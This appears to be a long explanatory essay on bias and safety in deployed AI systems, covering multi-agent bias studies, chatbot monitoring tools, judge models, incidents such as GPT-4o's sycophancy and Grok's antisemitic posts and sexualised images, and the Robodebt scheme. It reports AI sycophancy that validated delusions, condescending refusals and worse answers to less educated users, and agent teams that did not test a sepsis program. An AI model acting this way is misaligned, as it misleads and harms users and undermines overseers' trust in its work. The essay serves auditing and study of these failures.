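Testing each model separately cannot establish that a team of models will be fair, even if the models only vote. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 30% of creditworthy applicants in both group A and group B, and a lender follows the majority. In group A the models make their mistakes independently, so two or more of them wrongly reject the same applicant only 21.6% of the time. In group B they all wrongly reject the same people, so the majority still rejects 30%. Each model has the same error rate for both groups, but the majority vote produces a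 gap of 8.4 percentage points because it reduces errors only in group A.

Research on *ensembles*, which combine older kinds of models by voting or averaging, has found both benefits and harms. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) examined 168 ensembles in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*. On passenger records from the Titanic, some became fairer as training added more models, without separate bias correction. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) likewise reports that combining neural networks of the same design substantially improved results for minority groups. But in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), accuracy rose for both groups but more for one, as in the lending example. Gohar and colleagues also describe a nine-model ensemble in which the rate of favourable predictions differed by 20.3 points between men and women. Removing two models that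 were fair on their own cut the gap to 14.8 points.

### Teams that discuss their answers

Discussion makes the result harder to predict, because a model can change its answer after reading the other models' answers. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had teams of three language models predict credit risk and whether people earned more than $50,000. The table shows the gap in accuracy between predictions for men and for women for three of the teams that predicted income, each using two discussion formats.

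| Team | Gap for each model alone (points) | Gap for the team (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 and 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 and 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 and 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 was in all three teams, so its own gap of 10.9 points was a poor guide to the gap of a team containing it. The individual rows are somewhat uncertain because the test covered only 488 people, and fewer than ten changed predictions could explain why the team with Mistral Nemo did worse than its members.

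Across all 20 teams, discussion usually helped a little, shrinking the median accuracy gap by about 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. But in extreme cases, a team's bias was up to ten times that of one of its members. Such an increase could be small in absolute terms if the member's own gap was close to zero, but an organisation still cannot assume that its team will behave like the median one.

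### Emergency cases with one word changed

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested medical teams on 120 archived cases from one emergency department. Each case had five versions, which differed only in the patient's stated race (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or none given).

Each team had five copies of the same model. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers in two rounds of debate. A final call to the model turned the five answers into one decision, which included a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers tried five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four patterns of communication:

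- Every agent read all the others.
- Each agent read its two neighbours in a ring.
- Each agent read only the one before it in a chain.
- One agent acted as a hub and exchanged answers with the other four.

All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent triage on average than the white version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. The largest gap came from Mistral's model when every agent read all the others. In about 360 pairs of runs, that team rated the Black version more urgent 35 times, the white version more urgent 10 times, and the two equally urgent in the rest.

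The models already leaned this way when they answered alone, so discussion did not create the disparity. Wang and colleagues stress that the gap grew in 12 of the 20 combinations, but the average gap across all 20 was 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion. The figures also varied a good deal by chance. The gap in the first answers from Mistral's agents ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four communication patterns, even though the agents had not yet communicated. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that any particular pattern makes the bias worse, though it is good evidence that discussion did not remove it.

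### Why agreement did not reveal the gap

One case was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as white, all five agents chose level 3 and kept to it. When he was described as Black, three agents chose the more urgent level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of debate, those two had switched to level 2, so the team unanimously rated the same patient one level more urgent when he was described as Black.

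A doctor reading either record would see five agents agreeing on a defensible answer. The disparity appears only when someone compares the two records, and no agent saw both. Debate can expose an answer that differs from the others but not a bias that most of the agents share. In this case, the debate removed the two answers that matched the white version.

The agents' written explanations did not help either. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two models and asked every agent to explain its decision. The final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

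Checking accuracy would also have missed the problem. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the teams were about equally accurate for both versions. They underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it, so rating Black patients as more urgent sometimes brought the answer closer to the recorded level. The disparity can still do harm, because emergency departments have limited staff and a white patient with the same symptoms may wait longer. Overestimating urgency can also lead to unnecessary tests.

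Wang and colleagues recommend a *cross-version audit*, which involves running the whole team once on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions. It applies a paired test (two inputs that differ only in a group marker) to the team instead of to one model, and it requires no knowledge of how the agents communicate.

### Remedies that failed and one that worked

The researchers first tried to correct the final step by instructing it to ignore race and, in a separate test, by removing race from the case description it received. Neither change moved any gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew. The other agents had already received the patient's race, which still influenced the final decision through their triage levels.

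Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078.

The remedy that worked gave each of the five agents a different version of the same patient's description. The final step used their answers and a description that left out race. When every agent read all the others' answers, this cut the gap by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where each agent read only one other agent's answer, the gap persisted for two models and widened for three.

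Those percentages compare the gap between the ordinary team's two final decisions with the gap, at the end of debate, between the agent that saw the Black version and the agent that saw the white version. They therefore measure how far the agents converged, not how much fairer the final decision became. When agents see different versions, the final decision cannot depend on the patient's stated race, because the team receives the same five versions whatever that race is.

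Withholding the race word from every agent achieves the same thing more simply. The gap is then necessarily zero, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed. They suggest that their more elaborate method could still help when race can be inferred from other details, but their experiment did not test this because it changed only an explicit word.

The gaps were small. No hospital used these teams, no nurse or doctor reviewed their decisions, and all five models were open-weight, so the disparity might be larger, smaller or absent in a proprietary system at a working hospital.

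### Biases that single agents did not show

A group of agents can also develop a preference that its members did not seem to have. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes populations of 24 agents playing a naming game. In each game, two agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five games but no information that it belonged to a larger group. Each population still settled on a single letter, and populations settled on some letters much more often than others.

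The researchers traced one such bias in games where agents chose between the letters Q and M. Agents built on the model Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, showing no detectable preference. In their third game they picked it 56.3% of the time. By then they had different histories, and they treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M and then Q in two failed games chose M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became more common, which made it more likely to succeed and led agents to choose it even more often.

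A convention could also be fragile. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn a convention on the weaker letter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. When asked, most of the models they tested identified it as a coordination game. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that recognising the game might explain why agents try to agree, but not why they favour M over Q or abandon an established letter. The reply is persuasive about the collective bias, because the rules favour neither letter.

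Testing a single agent with an empty memory missed the bias, but testing the same agent with a range of invented histories would have revealed its uneven responses. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that uses such tests to predict what populations of agents will do. However, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the effects of group size are non-linear and differ between models, so a trial with a few agents may be a poor guide to a large deployment.

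The naming game tested preferences for letters, so it provides no direct evidence about race or sex. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested for such bias more directly by asking chains of agents to choose among three people for benefits such as a visa or an organ transplant. Each agent gave a probability for each person and passed on its reasons. The probabilities became more lopsided along the chain, and mixing two models did not prevent this. In one chain, the final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. But the published prompt told agents to consider age, race and gender, and they had to prefer somebody. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents can turn a slight preference into a strong one than of how they would treat applicants under ordinary instructions.

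Biases can also reinforce each other when agents have different jobs. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly told agents to favour female students when predicting who would fail a course. In a three-agent system built on Gemini 3, biasing all three agents together moved the gap between the sexes by 36.6 percentage points, while the shifts from biasing each agent alone added up to 18.8. One agent acted as a judge only when a conventional statistical model disagreed with the prediction, so a biased prediction sent more cases to the biased judge. GPT-5.4 was much less susceptible.

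### When no agent checks the whole

Dividing up the work creates a different problem, because a fault in the finished system may lie outside every agent's task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by one agent with programs written by a manager agent and eight coding agents. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

One program had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else was discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 a patient. So the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

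With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, at 3 points, so a model's drop on one task was a poor guide to its drop on the other.

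Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. The link was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model.

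The 84% figure depends on labels from another Claude model, which received the number of cases each program had missed before labelling the agents' behaviour. The tests of remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed who was responsible and measured the result. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by about 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points.

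Neither task measured differences between groups, so it is unknown whether a designated lead would also find disparities. But agents that each work on one part of a system can easily leave a cross-version audit undone, which is a good reason to assign it to a particular agent or person.

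## Chat assistants: behaviour that shows only in use, and how developers measure it

Researchers could score the sepsis program because it had one task and a fixed set of test patients, but a chat assistant has no single task. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) sorted a million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, and found people using it to debug code, interpret dreams, run fantasy games and model traffic, among thousands of other uses. They point out that before release, developers can only test for problems that somebody has thought of.

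Testers can also miss rare problems that they are looking for. If an assistant does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. In 100 million conversations a day, the same harm would occur about 10,000 times a day.

Developers change an assistant's behaviour mainly by training the model further or by editing the *system prompt*, the instructions they place before every conversation. Either change can reach every user within hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, all of whom started from the same default personality.

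### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of candour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions.

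OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals represent accuracy or safety, and others represent what users like. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

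An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has asked for flattery.

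OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But the A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which closely resembled the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in it, just as the health-care algorithm did well in tests of how accurately it predicted cost.

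Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the release had been a mistake. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before this failure. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems. Testing the model on conversations in which users propose bad ideas would probably have exposed the change before release. It was harder to foresee that several changes, each apparently harmless,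 would combine to cause the failure.

The cause of the flattery is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found differences between the system prompts before and after the rollback that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so a difference would not establish what originally caused it.

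OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates. The first promise matters most, because in April testers' doubts were not formal grounds for stopping the release.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

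Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI traced the episode to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI blamed. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging, like a human. xAI identified them by running experiments with parts of the instructions removed.

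The instruction about tone led Grok to produce more extremism in a thread of extremist posts, though it would do little harm in a friendly discussion of football. Because the behaviour depended on both the instructions and the thread, a test with ordinary posts could have missed it.

xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. The company then removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

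xAI's account of the cause partly conflicts with Musk's. The company called the fault independent of the underlying language model, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model (Maginative, 2025). Both could be partly right, since instructions can bring out tendencies that a model already has. Giving the same instructions and threads to other models would help separate the two causes.

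xAI may not have expected the old instructions to return, but it had plenty of warning about this type of failure. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. There was also a famous precedent from 2016, when users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts both episodes). Replaying a few hundred hostile threads after every change to Grok's code or instructions would have been a cheap precaution.

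### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of December 2025, X users began using a new Grok feature to alter photographs of real people. A news report on LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. It used AI-assisted analysis to classify 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

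The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more days and includes men and children. Its definition of a sexualised image is also broad and included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point, so the definition and any classification errors matter far more. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Neither total shows how many images depicted real people who had not consented.

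X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. By then several governments had opened investigations.

Of the three failures, this one is the hardest to describe as unforeseen. A tester could have found it by uploading a photograph and typing one of the requests above, without an extremist thread or an unlucky combination of training signals. Musk himself reposted images of people in bikinis early on, including one of Bill Gates. Only live data could have measured how many images the feature produced and how many of them showed women, because both depended on what users asked for. But xAI did not need those figures to know that the feature would undress people on request.

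### Worse answers for some users

People discovered these failures by seeing the offending replies, but a user cannot tell from an answer that someone else would have got a more accurate one.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara looked for such differences in GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. They asked each model 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the person's education, command of English and country, and also asked every question without a biography as a control.

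On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small declines could have been chance.

Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% in the control. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude declined a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered such questions correctly for other users.

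An ordinary accuracy test could not find this gap, because it gives the model no information about who is asking. In use, an assistant may learn a good deal about a person from earlier messages or a memory feature. However, a language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. The experiment is good evidence that these models could treat people differently based on such cues, but it does not measure how often real users got worse answers. It also covers models that their developers have long since replaced.

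### Emergency calls in two languages

More recent evidence comes from a different task, emergency police dispatch. American emergency centres already use AI to help sort non-emergency calls, and staff shortages may tempt them to extend its use. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave transcripts of invented emergency calls to 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model had to assign each call a priority level from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

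The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. In the religion and race tests, one version described a person as visibly Muslim or as a Black man, and the other gave no such description. In the gender tests, one version had a man where the other had a woman. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model and language, which produced 19,800 answers. They measured bias as the difference between the average priority levels of the two versions.

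Six of the scenarios involved violence in progress, such as a stabbing. In these scenarios, the models almost always chose the same level regardless of who was involved, and the average difference was 0.015 of a level. In the other nine, such as a man loitering near a monument, the right level was open to judgement, and the average difference was 0.207. An audit that used only clear-cut emergencies would have found almost no bias.

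The size of the bias also depended on the language:

| Detail that varied | Average difference in English (levels) | Average difference in Mandarin (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while race bias was about twice as large in English. The averages over all three categories were nearly identical (0.133 and 0.128), so a single score for each language would have hidden both differences. The direction of bias was the same in both languages in nine scenarios and opposite in three, and the remaining three showed no bias. These results mostly show a change in size, although Guey and colleagues conclude that bias "inverts in direction across languages".

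The models followed stereotypes in some scenarios but not in others. They gave a bag abandoned in a subway station higher priority when the man who left it appeared Muslim, but on average they gave the loitering man lower priority when he appeared Muslim. Claude accounted for much of that decrease, lowering the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the average priority in English by 0.22 levels, which could harm the caller by delaying help.

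Two design features weaken these results. The race test compared "a Black man" with no racial description, so part of the effect may come from adding any description. A third version with "a white man" would separate the effect of race from the effect of adding a description. The 30 runs used only ten wordings, three times each, at a setting that removes most random variation. The repeats therefore added little information, and the reported statistical significance is probably overstated. The large differences between clear and ambiguous calls are more convincing than the result from any single scenario.

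### Replaying a request under another name

Invented users and calls cannot establish what happens in an assistant's real conversations. OpenAI's researchers came closer by taking real requests and changing only the user's name, a paired test on live material. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, dating from late 2023 and early January 2024. The method works like this:

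1. Remove identifying details from the first message of each conversation, and sort the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a CV.
2. Generate new replies to the same message as if the user had, for example, a typically female name and then a typically male one.
3. Give both replies to a second language model, the *judge*, without revealing which name produced which reply.
4. Ask the judge whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
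5. Repeat the question with the replies in the opposite order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

The replies vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The researchers therefore subtract the pairs that run against the stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose an assistant suggests nursing to half of all users and medicine to the other half, regardless of name. In 25% of pairs the woman gets nursing and the man medicine, and in another 25% the reverse is true, so the net rate is zero. If it instead suggests nursing to 60% of women and 40% of men, those shares become 36% and 16%. The net rate is 20%, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%.

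Across random conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The judge found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race.

That finding is compatible with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, because a first name suggests a person's sex or ethnicity but conveys little about education, and the two teams measured quality differently. Replaying only the first message misses differences that build up during a conversation. Because the wording stays fixed, the method also cannot detect worse service for people who write in a particular dialect or in broken English.

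The judge was OpenAI's own GPT-4o. At first, the researchers included in its prompt which reply went to which group. It then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The researchers then measured the correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human raters on sets of about 50 pairs from public chat collections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

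| Comparison | Correlation between judge and humans | How often they agreed on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |

The low rates for gender are therefore much more trustworthy than those for Hispanic users. Eloundou and colleagues also tried judges from other companies and reported no substantial improvement. For Hispanic names, however, Meta's largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. The difference is uncertain because there were so few pairs, but it is a good reason to choose a judge separately for each comparison.

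### Grouping conversations by topic

Developers can swap the names in prompts to test for a disparity they already have in mind. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read the conversations.

Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for instance by describing the task the user wanted done. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar summaries into clusters. A language model gives each cluster a title and a description, and the system arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings for analysts to explore.

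Clio protects privacy in several steps. The model has instructions to leave private details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users, and another model removes descriptions that still reveal something private. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. These protections are imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about ways to extract private information from this kind of summary.

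To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because they change subject and contain slang and sarcasm. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to do regularly.

In one case Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. The company also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer and before the 2024 American elections.

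Developers can also use Clio to check other monitoring tools. Anthropic compared its safety filters with a separate model's ratings of how worrying each cluster was. The filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They had also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

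The same privacy rules limit what Clio can reveal about disparities. If a problem affects a few dozen people who speak an uncommon language, their cluster may be too small to keep. Clio does not support analysis by location, and its published version does not sort users by race or education. It records the language of each conversation, so a developer could compare how often an assistant refuses similar requests in English and in Spanish. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, which makes small patterns easier to find but weakens users' privacy.

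Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Its clusters are leads for a person to investigate.

### Classifying the values in a reply

Anthropic's researchers later used the same system to study how Claude behaves, as well as what people ask it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and excluded those that were mainly factual, leaving 308,210. A Claude model labelled the values evident in each of Claude's replies and recorded whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the values the user expressed.

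The labels included 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Claude strongly resisted a user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit material. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" helped the safety team find possible *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around an assistant's safeguards.

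Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but an accurate label does not establish that the reply was good. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges where a user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was sensible responsiveness or sycophancy. The sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o might well have scored highly for "empathy" and "support". Using Claude to judge its own replies adds to the difficulty, because its training to be helpful may predispose it to find helpfulness in them.

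The method also needs many real conversations, so a developer cannot use it before release. A separate problem is how to turn a stated value into an indicator with a definite pass or fail.

### Looking for disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more specific harm, disempowerment. They defined an interaction as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these harms.

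The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each type of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what had happened in them, and Clio grouped the descriptions.

Among the severe cases, potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. In some of the cases found, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but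 in under 1% of those about software. A test set of mostly programming questions would therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

The risk was higher for users who seemed vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis or isolation. This suggests a disparity that a comparison by sex or race might miss. However, the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the harm from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation may have raised both ratings.

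In another part of the study, which is directly relevant to the GPT-4o case, researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. But they were still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users had not noticed the mistake. Training on such ratings can therefore reward the harm a developer wants to prevent.

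The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How far to trust a model as judge

More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings in this study were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human chose none, mild or moderate, and would miss every severe case.

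Rating errors distort an estimate more when the harm is rare. If the judge wrongly rated 0.04% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the reported 0.076%. The first screening step, however, dropped about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which lowers the estimates. Sharma and colleagues reasonably present their figures as a broad picture rather than as precise rates.

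A judge can also create or hide a disparity if its accuracy differs between groups. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations in both English and Mandarin, and the judge catches 90% of them in English but only 60% in Mandarin. The developer will record rates of 0.9% and 0.6%, and may conclude that Mandarin speakers are safer. An overall agreement figure will not reveal the error. To find it, people need to rate a sample from each group, including conversations that the judge passed as harmless. Such samples are hard to obtain because of users' privacy, so OpenAI's human raters used public chats, which may differ from private ones.

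## How automated decisions come to dehumanise people

A system that treats everybody equally badly creates no disparity, but it can still dehumanise people.

Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. The *animalistic* form denies people the qualities that set humans apart from animals, such as self-control, refined emotion and moral sense. Racist propaganda that compares people to apes or vermin is an example. The *mechanistic* form denies people qualities central to being human, whether or not other animals share them, and so represents people as objects or machines. Critics of modern medicine, for instance, accuse it of standardising care, neglecting what patients feel and treating them as passive bodies.

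Haslam regards dehumanisation as an everyday occurrence that does not require hatred or conflict. An office can reduce people to case numbers without anyone there wishing them harm. This mechanistic form of dehumanisation is the main risk when software makes decisions about jobs and benefits, whereas the sexualised images that Grok made of women are closer to what feminist writers call objectification.

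### Why an accurate system can still dehumanise

A correct decision can still dehumanise someone through how an organisation reaches it and how it deals with the person afterwards. Suppose a benefits office has software that never makes a mistake. It correctly stops a woman's payments and sends her a letter that gives no reason. When she rings the office, the clerk can only read the letter back to her, and nothing she said could have made any difference to the decision.

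People put up with a good deal of this, however. A tax office works out millions of bills from a few figures each, and hardly anyone calls that dehumanising. Applying one rule to everyone can even be a form of respect, since it protects people from an official's whims. Deciding from a record is therefore not enough to dehumanise someone. The danger is much greater when four things happen together:

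1. A record stands in for the person. The office decides from data it already holds, without checking whether the data fit the case.
2. The person must disprove the record. If they cannot, or do not reply, the office treats the record as true.
3. Staff defer to the result because they trust it, have no time to check it or have orders not to.
4. Nobody who can hear the case has the power to change the result.

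Haslam cites Herbert Kelman's view that dehumanising people includes no longer seeing them as distinguishable from others and able to make choices. The four steps can have this effect even if no official thinks badly of the person, because the person's own account no longer counts.

These steps also hide mistakes. An office that treats silence as agreement will count an unanswered false accusation as a correct one, so its figures will make the system look more accurate than it is.

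### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt demanded that people repay supposed welfare overpayments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported on it in July 2023.

The benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers reported for the year or for a period of employment. Software compared those totals with what people had told the Department of Human Services, and the department asked anyone whose figures differed to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period and recalculated their benefit.

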